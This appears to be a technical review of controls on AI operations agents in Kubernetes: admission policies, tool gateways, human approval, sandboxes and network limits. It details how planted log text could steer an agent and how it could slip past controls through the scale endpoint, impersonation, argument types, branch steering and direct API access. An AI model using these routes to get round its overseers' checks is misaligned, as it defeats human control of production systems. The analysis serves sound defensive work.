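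However, a Scale object stores the number of replicas differently from a Deployment. Kubernetes' *scale v1 autoscaling* defines Scale's replicas field as the desired number of instances. A Deployment distinguishes an empty replicas field from a zero, but in an older copy of the Kubernetes source code published by NetApp, the field in Scale is an optional plain integer, so an unset number looks the same as zero. Software that omits unset optional fields may therefore omit a zero. If the API server does this before it evaluates the policy, the policy has no number to check and allows the request. A team should test this on its own version of Kubernetes by sending a scale request for zero replicas under an account the rule covers.

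Assuming RBAC allows each request, the printed rule gives these results for an attempt to set "checkout" to zero:

| Identity at admission | Patch to the Deployment | Request to the scale endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's account in "agents" | Refused | May pass |
| Tool server's account | Passes | Passes |
| User impersonated by the tool server | Passes | Passes |

The rule is certain to refuse only one of the six requests. In the preprint's architecture, nobody should be able to send that request, because the agents have no network route to the API server.

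### What is left of the independence claim

Podala Narasimha describes three enforcement points that protect against the planted log line. One agent reads the logs and passes a summary, as quoted data, to a second agent that plans the response. If the planning agent still requests zero replicas, the gateway denies the call. If a misconfigured gateway allows the call, the admission policy rejects the request.

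The policy as printed lacks the last of these. Separating the two agents makes planted text less likely to affect the plan, but the summary can still contain a false diagnosis, and the planning agent is a model that may base its plan on it. Under the preprint's first rule, the separation is therefore no guarantee. The gateway is then the only control that would certainly stop the request, and one mistake in its configuration would be enough to take "checkout" down.

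The loss can be large. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the gateway and the admission policy would each miss one harmful request in 50. If their misses were independent, one harmful request in 2,500 would get past both. If the admission policy never applies, one in 50 gets through, the same as with the gateway alone.

Even a working pair of controls may miss the same requests if one person wrote both from the same list of dangers. Both of the preprint's policies forbid zero replicas, and neither forbids cutting a busy service from 20 replicas to one. (In production, the gateway would at least hold that change for approval.)

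None of this counts heavily against the design. The preprint calls its policies illustrative and says it reports no red-team exercise on them. It also proposes the right experiment, which is to turn off the layers above a control and check that the control prevents the harm on its own. A team could turn off the gateway's policy in a test cluster and try all six requests in an afternoon.

### Repairs

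The smallest fix for the first fault is to add the tool servers' namespace to the match condition, but that works only until someone installs a tool server in another namespace. Selecting requests by what they change is safer. In one Kubernetes example, a binding applies only in namespaces with a certain label. A team could label its production namespaces, apply the rule to everyone who makes changes there, and exempt one small group for emergencies. The rule would then cover a new tool server from its first request, provided the agent cannot edit namespace labels.

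The list of protected namespaces also needs attention, because the printed rule covers "agents" and the "kube-" namespaces but leaves out those that contain the tool servers and the gateway. If a tool server's role let it patch the gateway's Deployment, an agent could disable the gateway through that server.

Selecting requests by namespace also fixes the second fault, because the rule no longer depends on the requester's name. However, if the engineer belongs to the emergency group and a tool server is allowed to impersonate both the engineer and that group, the agent inherits the exemption. No tool server should be allowed to impersonate an exempt identity.

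Different rules for people and agents are harder to enforce. The tool server could add a marker group to every impersonated request, and the policy could check for it, but RBAC cannot force the tool server to add it. The Kubernetes project discusses another method, in which a program first checks with the API server whether the user may perform the action and then sends the request under its own account. If the tool server did this, admission would receive the tool server's own name, and both the tool server and the user would need permission for the action. However, the audit log would attribute the action to the tool server, and a compromised tool server could skip the check.

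To fix the third fault, the rule should accept a scale request only if the replica count is present and above zero. This works whether or not the API server omits the count when it is zero.

An admission policy can also restrict the role with three combinations, which still let the agent shut down a service and change its pods' ServiceAccount. The policy can compare the existing object with the new one, so for an agent whose only job is restarting services, it could require the number of replicas, the containers and the ServiceAccount to stay the same. The agent could still restart "checkout" but could no longer stop it or use another account's permissions. It also couldn't roll back a faulty image, so such a policy suits only an agent with a narrow job.

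### Permissions that carry their own conditions

The underlying cause of the first fault is that the team has to name the agent's accounts twice, once in the binding that grants a broad permission and again in the policy that takes part of it back, and the two lists can stop matching. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) lists this duplication among nine drawbacks of combining RBAC with admission policies. The denial must also be active before the grant is made and stay active until after the grant is removed. Users who ask the API server what they may do get no warning of the denial. Anyone who may create these policies can write one that blocks every change in the cluster, so a team that runs a single namespace can't safely have that permission.

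The proposal, called conditional authorization, would let a permission include a condition. For the operations agent, the API server's authorization stage could allow the patch on the condition that the number of replicas stays above zero. The API server would keep this condition with the request and evaluate it at admission, when the request's contents are available. It would immediately refuse any request that would be denied regardless of its contents.

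If a mistake about identity kept a conditional permission from matching an account, the account would lack that permission, so its legitimate requests would fail and someone would soon notice. The same mistake in an admission policy lets the account escape the restriction. Conditions could also cover cases that RBAC handles badly today, such as letting a program issue ServiceAccount tokens for one audience only.

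A preview of the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.37 lists conditional authorization as an alpha feature that is off by default. The proposal leaves support for conditions in RBAC to later work, so a team would need a different authorization module to use them. At first, the API server would enforce conditions only for writes and for connections such as running a command in a pod, so an agent's read permissions would stay as coarse as they are now.

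### What no rule in the API server can judge

Even after a team has made all these repairs, the operations agent can restart the wrong service. For example, while handling an alert about "checkout", it might read a misleading error message, conclude that the cart service is at fault, and restart "cart". Every check would pass, because the agent and the engineer it acts for are both allowed to restart "cart" and the patch changes only the restart time. Podala Narasimha lists such cases among the remaining risks, because a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise.

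An admission policy evaluates a request using the old and new objects, the namespace, the requester's details and any parameters the team has set. It has no access to the alert, the logs or the engineer's message. It also has no access to earlier requests, so a limit on how many replicas one request may remove would not stop an agent that removes them over several smaller requests.

Policy parameters can give the API server some information about the task. A policy can read values from a separate object, so whoever assigns the task could write "checkout" into that object, and the policy could refuse changes to any other Deployment. That would have stopped the restart of "cart". But someone has to turn "sort out checkout" into a list of permitted objects before anyone knows what is wrong, and if the fault is in the cart service, the list blocks the repair. Also, if a shared tool server works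 on several tasks at once under one account, the API server can't match each request to its list.

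## Checks on individual tool calls and human approval

An agent gateway can use some information that the API server cannot, such as the agent's earlier calls. It can also hold a call for half an hour while a person decides whether to approve it.

### What the gateway does with a call

In Podala Narasimha's design, a call to restart "checkout" goes through five steps at the gateway:

1. The gateway identifies the agent by its workload identity and the user, if there is one, by a token.
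2. It reads the tool name, `k8s_rollout_restart`, and the arguments, which name the Deployment and its namespace.
3. It sends all this, with details of the session, to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules and returns a decision.
4. It forwards the call, refuses it or holds it for a person.
5. It records the call and the decision under an identifier that links them to the rest of the task.

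The gateway has to read each tool call's arguments because scaling "checkout" to five replicas and scaling it to zero use the same tool. A list of permitted tools would allow both or neither.

When a team approves a tool server, the gateway also stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool description, and it quarantines the server if a description changes. This would stop the attack through a server approved months earlier, but it would not catch a description that was misleading from the start.

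### Three calls under one policy

Podala Narasimha prints a short policy for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. In plain words, its rules are:

- Refuse to scale anything to zero.
- Refuse any call that names a namespace outside the agent's own list.
- Allow four reading tools in the listed namespaces.
- Allow pull requests to the agent's approved repositories.
- Allow restarts and scaling in listed production namespaces, once a person approves.
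- Refuse everything else.

Suppose "prod-payments" is on the agent's list. Three calls then have three different results:

| Call | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs of "checkout" | Reading tool in a listed namespace | Forwarded at once |
| Restart "checkout" | Disruptive tool in production | Held for approval |
| Scale "checkout" to zero | Ban on zero replicas | Refused, with no option to approve |

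Because of the last rule, most mistakes in this policy block legitimate work rather than allow harmful actions. For example, the design elsewhere lets agents make changes such as a restart in a development namespace unattended, but no rule in this policy allows that restart, so the gateway will refuse it and someone will soon complain.

The ban on zero is easier to get around because it applies only to the scaling tool and only to the number zero. If the team later adds a general patch tool to the disruptive list, a patch that sets the replicas to zero needs only an approval. A scaling call also needs only an approval if the agent sends the zero as text and the tool server converts it to a number, because the policy language treats the two as different. Checking each argument's type first would fix the second problem. Narrow tools, such as one that only restarts a workload, avoid both problems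 because they don't take a replica count.

None of the printed rules uses the user's identity either, although the gateway sends it to the policy engine. If a developer with read access asks for a restart, the gateway holds the call for approval, just as it would for an engineer. The tool server or the person who approves the call must then check whether the developer is allowed to restart anything.

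Rules based on tool names and arguments have worked well in tests outside Kubernetes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with the earlier system Progent on AgentDojo's office and banking tasks. No planted attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, agents using either system still completed about 59–60% of the banking tasks and 87–89% of the office tasks. A planted instruction to restart "cart" would be harder to stop, because the call looks exactly like a legitimate one.

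Someone also has to write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a proxy in which a language model sorts tools into categories such as deleting or spending, so that one rule can cover many tools. In a simulated ban on each category, the proxy let through 14% of the tools in that category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. An operations team with a dozen tools can sort them by hand and avoid these errors.

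### Paths around the gateway

A gateway has no effect on a call that doesn't pass through it. If the agent's pod has a ServiceAccount token that can patch Deployments and a network route to the API server, a script in the pod can scale "checkout" to zero directly. The gateway then can't require approval, count the change against a budget or record it. An admission policy may still reject the request.

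These paths are closed only if the agent's own account has no rights in the cluster, the network blocks the pod from the API server, and tool servers accept calls only from the gateway. A team can test this by trying to reach the API server and every tool server from inside the agent's pod and checking that every attempt fails.

In the IO+ interview, Kaptein objects that a gateway inspects what the model proposes, not what the agent's code then executes. This is a fair criticism of a gateway between the agent and the model. A gateway in front of the tool servers receives the calls that the code sends to them, but it misses calls to tools built into the agent itself, such as a shell.

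Kaptein's company sells a library that runs inside the agent's process and can check built-in tools too. However, an attacker who runs code in that process may be able to switch the library off, so it can't replace a check outside the agent. Kaptein also warns that such a control covers only the actions someone has connected to it.

### Approving one exact call

When the gateway holds the restart, Podala Narasimha's design gives the on-call engineer the requester's name, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. If the engineer approves, the gateway stores the approval with a hash of the tool name and arguments,

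$$h = H(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}).$$

It computes the hash again before forwarding the call. An approval to restart "checkout" can't be used to restart "cart", because the hashes would differ. The approval also expires, and it should work only once, since an approval valid for ten minutes could otherwise be used for ten identical restarts.

The agent's stated reason for a call deserves less trust than the call's arguments because the model wrote the reason, possibly after reading a false diagnosis in a log. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking the facts in an approval prompt from a trusted record of the calls, never from the agent's description.

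### When the object changes before the call runs

The hash covers the request but not the object it will change. Suppose "checkout" has three replicas and the agent asks for five. The engineer approves ten minutes later, but by then a colleague has raised the number to 12. The arguments haven't changed, so the hash still matches and the call runs. It removes seven replicas, although the engineer expected it to add two.

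Kubernetes can catch this with resourceVersion, a field on every stored object that the API server changes each time anything writes to the object. A program can include the version it read in its update. If the stored version has changed since, the API server rejects the update with status code 409.

The gateway could record the object's resourceVersion when it prepares the preview, include it in the hash, and have the tool server send it with the patch. The colleague's change would then make the approved call fail, and the agent would have to request approval again with a new preview. If a patch contains no resourceVersion, the API server applies it even if the object has changed since the preview.

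The check is also too sensitive for use during an outage. A Deployment's status includes the number of working pods, and each status update changes the resourceVersion. While "checkout" is failing, its resourceVersion may change every few seconds, so an approved repair might never go through.

A better method is for the tool server to read the object again just before acting and compare the fields the engineer relied on, such as the image and the replica count. If they are unchanged, it sends the patch with the version it has just read, and the 409 check detects any change made between the read and the write. No version check detects changes to other objects. If the database behind "checkout" fails after the engineer approves, the Deployment's settings are still the same and the restart goes ahead. A short expiry time on the approval makes this less likely.

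### How often people approve

These precautions don't help if the engineer approves a change without reading it. There are no published figures on approvals of cluster changes, but there are several on approvals in other settings.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in sessions where one prompt was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

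Anthropic published these results to explain why a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most approval prompts by default. The company had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not risking their own systems, and an engineer responsible for a payments service would probably read the commands more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

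In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background approved or denied every action of a simulated personal assistant. They approved 40.3% of the actions outside the assigned task, including 88.2% of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight and 20.6% of public posts about the trip. They were better at stopping actions that looked harmful than ones that looked helpful, so a person may also approve an unrequested restart during an outage because it looks helpful.

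Another group in the same study set rules in advance, which should have reduced the need for their attention. But they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about.

Better prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review office tasks, half of them malicious. In one, a user has told an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw invoice rows. The study used four kinds of prompt, each with 20 reviewers:

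| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether the last prompt helped more than the full log, since the study was too small to rule out no difference. For the operations agent, the easiest improvement would be to print the engineer's original request above the call, so that a reviewer could see, for example, that the engineer asked to restart "checkout" but the agent is trying to restart "cart".

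Reading takes time, however. If an agent handles 200 alerts a day and each needs one approval that takes 33 seconds, somebody spends about 1.8 hours a day on approvals. Many people avoid this work by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear; some cases had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that when software practitioners repeatedly approve actions, the reason may be fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. It recommends that prompts state whether an action can be undone.

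An organisation can test whether its reviewers scrutinise what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. It also suggests inserting deliberately wrong proposals, which the system blocks even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve most of these, the agent is in practice acting on its own, even if the policy requires human approval.

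### Approvals the agent cannot give itself

Human approval also fails as a check if the agent can give the approval itself. Suppose the engineer approves calls by replying "yes" in a chat channel where the agent can post under the engineer's name. Planted text could then lead the agent to request a call and approve it.

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a rule against this. For the most serious actions, the approval channel must be outside the agent's environment, the agent must be unable to read or write to it, and the person approving must prove their identity with a separate factor, such as a code on a phone. Despite its name, the system controls agents' access to a company's documents and business tools, and Kubernetes is only an analogy.

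Mouzouni checked the published documentation of four platforms (Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI) against these conditions. All four offered some form of human approval, but none met all three. Copilot Studio came closest to meeting the first because it can ask for approval by email, but the reply returns to the agent's workflow as readable data. One person did the survey, and the products may have changed since early 2026.

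The paper has a second rule, that an agent's permissions must be a strict subset of its user's:

$$P_{\text{agent}} \subset P_{\text{user}}.$$

The agent must be denied at least one action that its user may take, and no action may require weaker approval for the agent than for the user. This rule is stricter than the intersection $U \cap A$, which allows an agent everything its user may do if the agent's own role is broad enough. But it does little to limit excess permission, because an agent with 59 of its user's 60 combinations of verb, resource and namespace satisfies it even if the agent's task needs only three.

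Mouzouni's prototype has 92 automated tests, in which it refused every attempt to register an agent with as many permissions as its user. It also passed all eight tests of the separate approval channel, including attempts to guess codes and reuse old ones, but it only simulates that channel. Nobody had yet run the checker on the formal model of the permission rules.

In a further test with five attack scenarios, ordinary role-based permissions blocked four and the full system blocked all five. The scenario that only the full system blocked was an email containing confidential prices. The system did not recognise the prices, but it required strong approval for the email, so the result still depends on the person who approves. Across 200 queries on invented company data, the full system leaked 307 items from other departments, while a simple filter leaked none. Mouzouni attributes the leaks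 to deliberate sharing between departments.

### Review through pull requests

Many teams already have a slower form of approval. They keep the description of their cluster in a Git repository, and a program such as Argo CD applies each proposed change, called a pull request, after a person has reviewed and merged it. Podala Narasimha would let agents propose any change they can make directly as a pull request instead, and would have most repairs made this way. For these repairs, the agent needs no write access to the cluster, and the team gets a history of the changes and an easy way to undo them.

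People may also read a whole proposal more carefully than a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, so the figures do not show that users catch more dangers in plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the coding agent Devin asks for separate approvals of the plan and the pull request.

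*The Four Pillars of Agentic AI Infrastructure on Kubernetes* (Körbächer, 2026) objects that human review of every infrastructure change is a "brick wall" for agents. An agent may need a Python environment for a few minutes to process some data, and an hour's wait for someone to merge a pull request is too long. Körbächer is right about that case, but a temporary environment with no credentials and a time limit carries much less risk than a change to a production Deployment, so a team can review a template for such environments once, through a pull request, and let agents create copies up to a fixed number.

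Körbächer's objection is harder to answer for urgent repairs. If "checkout" is failing at 3 a.m., a restart can't wait for the usual reviewers, and it makes no lasting change worth keeping in Git. Holding the call until one on-call engineer approves it works better here. Pull requests are best for changes meant to last, such as a new image or connection limit. Even then, an agent misled by a log can write a plausible but harmful change that only the reviewer can stop.

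### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

Requiring approval for everything produces the fatigue described above, so teams need a way to decide which calls can go ahead alone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order: refuse forbidden actions first, allow low-risk ones next, and send the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Podala Narasimha also takes the environment into account:

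| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

A single agent can also move through stages. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes four, from shadow mode to autonomous operation. In shadow mode, an agent usually works on real alerts but only records what it would have done.

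The difficulty is deciding when the agent has earned the next stage. If it has made $n$ proposals and none was harmful, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of harmful proposals is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean proposals, the rate of harmful proposals could still be 1%, which at 200 alerts a day means two harmful changes a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean proposals, or 150 days of alerts. The calculation also assumes that later alerts will resemble earlier ones, which an attacker can prevent. A clean trial is therefore good evidence for letting an agent restart a stateless web service without approval, but not for letting it change the ledger.

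### Budgets and circuit breakers

A cap on how many times an agent can repeat a permitted action limits the damage when that action turns out to be wrong. For example, the gateway can count restarts per Deployment and refuse the fourth. It keeps the count outside the agent's context, so a new session doesn't reset it.

A limit per object is not enough, however. With 3 restarts per object and 40 objects within reach, the agent can still make 3 × 40 = 120 restarts. A limit on the whole session is needed too. If $b_i$ is the limit for object $i$ and $B$ is the limit for the session, the most the agent can do in one session is

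$$\min\left(\sum_i b_i,\; B\right).$$

A limit of 10 restarts per session cuts the 120 restarts to 10. But 12 alerts can start 12 sessions, which together allow 120 restarts again, so the agent also needs an hourly limit across all its sessions. Podala Narasimha's budgets cover tool calls, changes per time window, model usage and money.

The effect of a budget also depends on what it counts. A budget of five scaling requests would let an agent remove 50 replicas in steps of ten. A limit of five replicas removed per hour would prevent that, and so catch the gradual shutdown that an admission policy misses.

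A circuit breaker stops the agent before the budget runs out and passes the incident to a person. In Podala Narasimha's design, the breaker trips after several failed repairs of one object, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the error rate that caused the alert. The last condition would stop an agent that keeps restarting "checkout" when a failing database is causing the errors. Claude Code has a simple version that goes back to asking the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session.

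An attacker who can plant log lines might deliberately provoke refused calls to trip the breaker and stop the repair agent just before a real attack. A tripped breaker should therefore raise an alarm as well as pause the agent.

### Rules about sequences of actions

A budget limits how many actions an agent can take, regardless of how those actions relate. Kaptein's product checks each action against everything the agent has already done in the task, so it can block an email once the agent has read customer data. In a cluster, a similar rule could stop an agent from draining a second node until all the pods from the first are running elsewhere.

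The simplest rules of this kind block too much. An operations agent reads private configuration in nearly every task, so a ban on sending anything out afterwards would stop it from updating a ticket. A more precise rule needs to know whether the message contains the private data. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues records which inputs each file came from. If the agent makes a file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the file inherits the recorded origins $\mathcal{L}$ of them all:

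$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

Before each important action, the monitor compares these origins with the user's restrictions and labels the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It detected 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block both violations and unknowns, one agent did something unauthorized in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and a second agent did so in 7, down from 58. With blocking on, each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks.

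These tests used simulated office tasks and two small models, so the rates may not carry over to a cluster, but a complete record probably matters there too. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the monitor caught 69 with its full memory of the task and only 16 without it. When part of the record was missing, it caught 51, and ordinary work suffered because the monitor returned "unknown" for so many actions. An agent that runs its own shell scripts would leave similar gaps in the record.

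### Separating the reader from the planner

All these checks apply after the model has chosen an action. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. This model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads logs, emails and other untrusted text, but has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or a number. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every call.

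Suppose an engineer asks the agent to find the service causing the checkout errors and restart it. The planner writes three steps: fetch the logs, have the reader extract the name of the faulty service, and restart that service. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the logs to scale a service to zero replicas, it now has no effect, because the program contains no scaling step. But planted text can still make the reader return "cart", even if another service is at fault. The interpreter records that the name came from a log and could require approval for the restart, but this rule would also require approval when there is no attack, because the name comes from a log then too.

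Podala Narasimha's use of separate reading and planning agents is a weaker version of this, because the planning agent receives the reading agent's summary as text, whereas CaMeL's planner finishes writing its program before any model reads the logs.

*ATrust* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it made the agent more secure but much less able to complete its tasks. Without protection, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time. With CaMeL, none succeeded in three of the four groups of tasks, and 0.7% succeeded in the fourth, travel. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 61.5% to 37.0%, and on travel tasks without any attack it fell from 55% to 5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and newer models may write better plans.

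CaMeL's security also depends on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that a different kind of attack succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's separation alone and 0% with its strictest tracking and policies. A full set of such policies would be hard to write for a real system.

Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) controls the flow of data without splitting the agent in two. It reports a task completion rate similar to CaMeL's and one successful injection, in which the agent only quoted a hotel review. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) keeps the split and applies it to agents that operate a computer's screen. Its planner writes many branches in advance to handle surprises. Large commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance under this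 design.

Branches create a new weakness, which that paper calls branch steering. A plan for "checkout" might add replicas if the logs show overload and roll back to last week's image if they show a faulty release. An attacker who can write to the logs can't add a step to this plan but can trigger the rollback, which may restore a security hole that this week's release fixed.

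## Isolation of agent code and limits on network access

A gateway checks the calls an agent makes through its tools, but a script that the agent writes can do anything allowed by the kernel it runs on, the credentials it can read and the network connections it can open. For example, the operations agent may write 40 lines of Python to compare a week of error rates and run them immediately, without review. If a planted log line misled the model, an attacker has in effect written part of that script.

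### Containers share a kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from it. On a Kubernetes node, all the containers share one kernel, which keeps their files and processes apart, so a single flaw in that part of the kernel can let a script in one container reach another.

A script that takes over the node can read the tokens and secrets of the other pods on it, so the agent in effect gains their permissions too. The founder of a company that sells stronger isolation told LinuxInsider that frontier models have sometimes escaped misconfigured containers in controlled tests.

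Misconfiguration is the easier problem to fix. In a namespace that enforces Kubernetes's "restricted" pod-security standard, the API server refuses privileged pods and pods that mount the node's own files. Podala Narasimha recommends enforcing this standard wherever agents or sandboxes run. However, it doesn't fix flaws in the kernel.

People who build these systems disagree about which agents need more than a container. Superuser, an OpenInfra community publication, reports on a 2026 panel that discussed the question. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, said that agents that only summarise text may be fine in ordinary containers, while agents that run generated code need strict isolation. Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA would isolate any workload its operator doesn't fully trust, because injected text can redirect even a summarising agent. Kuo's rule works as long as the summarising agent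 can't run code. Some of kagent's Python agents have a shell that nobody configured, so a team has to check whether its agents can run code.

### gVisor and Kata Containers

A pod can ask for a different container runtime in a field called `runtimeClassName`. Two open-source runtimes, gVisor and Kata Containers, put another kernel between the script and the node:

| Runtime | What handles the script's system calls | What an attack has to defeat to reach the node |
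|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The node's kernel | The node's kernel |
| gVisor | A kernel that runs as an ordinary program and makes limited use of the node's kernel | gVisor, then the node's kernel |
| Kata Containers | A separate kernel inside a lightweight virtual machine | The virtual machine's kernel and the software that runs the machine |

Both runtimes can have flaws of their own, which Podala Narasimha counts among the remaining risks. The Superuser panel favoured Kata, but its members included Kata's founder and a member of the project's architecture committee.

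gVisor mainly slows programs that make many system calls. If each of $n$ calls takes $\delta$ longer, a script that used to take time $T$ takes

$$T + n\delta.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 2 microseconds, an invented figure. A script that computes for a minute and makes 10,000 calls loses an unnoticeable 0.02 seconds, while one that searches millions of small files and makes 20 million calls loses 40 seconds. Kata's overhead comes mostly from starting a virtual machine and keeping its kernel in memory, so a node with 50 sandboxes also runs 50 extra kernels. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of either runtime, and the company interviewed by LinuxInsider claims "near-zero overhead" for its own product without giving any measurements, so a team should time its agents' typical scripts under both runtimes.

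### The Agent Sandbox resource

The runtime is only one of the settings a team has to get right for each sandbox. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project meant to standardise the others. The project's Sandbox object describes one pod with a stable name and, if needed, storage that survives a restart. Agent Sandbox manages these pods, but a runtime such as gVisor or Kata provides the isolation.

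Agent Sandbox 1.0.2 uses version v1beta1 of the Sandbox API, which replaced v1alpha1 in a June 2026 test release. Podala Narasimha's example sandbox still uses v1alpha1, so a team that copies it would need to update it first.

The name "Sandbox" promises more than the object delivers by default. Agent Sandbox's *Documentation* calls the depth of isolation "a deployment choice", and the project's introductory example specifies only a name and a container image. That produces an ordinary container on the node's kernel. A team can also create sandboxes from a reusable template, which has safer defaults, as Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* sets out:

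| Default | Sandbox created directly | Sandbox created from a template |
|---|---|---|
| Separate kernel | No, unless the team names a runtime | No, unless the team names a runtime |
| ServiceAccount token | Mounted, as in any pod | Not mounted |
| Outgoing traffic | No policy from Agent Sandbox | Public internet allowed, internal addresses blocked |
| Expiry | None | None |

An admission policy can make the safer settings compulsory. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* rejects any Sandbox object that lacks gVisor, mounts a token or requests privileged access to the node. The project tests the policy by submitting one compliant sandbox and 17 faulty ones to a real API server, which rejects the 17. But the policy covers only Sandbox objects, so an agent that is allowed to create ordinary pods can avoid it by creating one. Its listed checks also don't cover network access.

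Sandbox expiry matters because a file left behind by one session can influence the next. Podala Narasimha recommends creating a new sandbox for each session and deleting it afterwards. Starting a pod takes about a second, according to Kubernetes (2026), and teams are tempted to reuse old pods to avoid that delay. A warm pool removes the delay by keeping sandboxes ready for agents to claim.

A warm pool can also keep sandboxes made from a faulty template after the template is corrected. Suppose a team has 20 unclaimed sandboxes in a pool, finds that their template doesn't name gVisor, and corrects it. By default, the pool keeps the 20 old sandboxes until someone claims or deletes them, so up to 20 later sessions may still run on the node's kernel. Another setting replaces unclaimed sandboxes immediately, but neither setting replaces one that an agent is already using, so the team has to end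 those sessions itself.

### No credentials in the sandbox

A separate kernel doesn't limit what a script can do with a valid credential. A script with a token that permits patching Deployments can scale "checkout" to zero from inside an isolated virtual machine.

An agent's reach consists of its own account's rights $A(s)$, its cloud identity's rights $C$, and the actions it can take through tool servers. A script in a well-configured sandbox should have none of these. Leaving the account's token out of the sandbox removes $A(s)$. Blocking the cloud provider's internal addresses for issuing credentials removes $C$, provided no cloud key is stored in the sandbox. Blocking connections to tool servers removes the actions available through them. The script can still compute and return a result, which is enough to compare error rates.

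Agent Sandbox's default network policy blocks internal addresses, but many clusters have an API server with a public address. On such a cluster, a script can still contact the API server, and only the lack of a token keeps it from making changes.

A script sometimes needs to call an outside service that requires a key. Ibryam describes a proxy that checks the destination and adds the key after the request has left the sandbox, so the script never has the key. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, goes further with the credentials used to call the model. According to its *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a trusted program outside the sandbox runs the agent loop and makes every call to the model. The sandbox carries out the agent's commands and has no access to the model.

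kagent's *Agent sandbox* describes a weaker arrangement. It restricts where code may write files but not which files it may read, so a script could read any token mounted in the pod.

### Blocking outgoing traffic by default

By default, a Kubernetes pod can open a connection to any address, but a NetworkPolicy object can limit this. Once a policy for egress (traffic leaving the pod) applies to a pod, the pod can open only the connections that at least one such policy lists, and an empty list blocks them all. Podala Narasimha starts from an empty list, then allows the agent's pod to look up names and connect to the agent gateway and one model endpoint. Sandboxes normally get no outside connections, and a task that needs the internet requires human approval and must go through a proxy that inspects the traffic.

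Default network limits vary considerably between projects. METR's sandboxes can reach only the cluster's name service and other pods in the same test unless someone allows more. kagent's sandboxes block every outside host that isn't on a list. A template from Agent Sandbox leaves the whole public internet open, although the release notes that introduced this policy call it "strict isolation". The policy protects the cluster from code in the sandbox but doesn't stop data from leaving. It would also have allowed the connections that agents misused in the AI Security Institute's tests.

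The API server stores a NetworkPolicy, but a network plugin has to enforce it, and some clusters have no plugin that can. According to Agent Sandbox's instructions for Microsoft's service, such clusters silently ignore the policy. An engineer who creates a policy there gets the usual confirmation and can list the policy, yet the connections it forbids still work. In terms of the four sets, the written policy $W$ forbids these connections, but the effective permission $P$ includes them.

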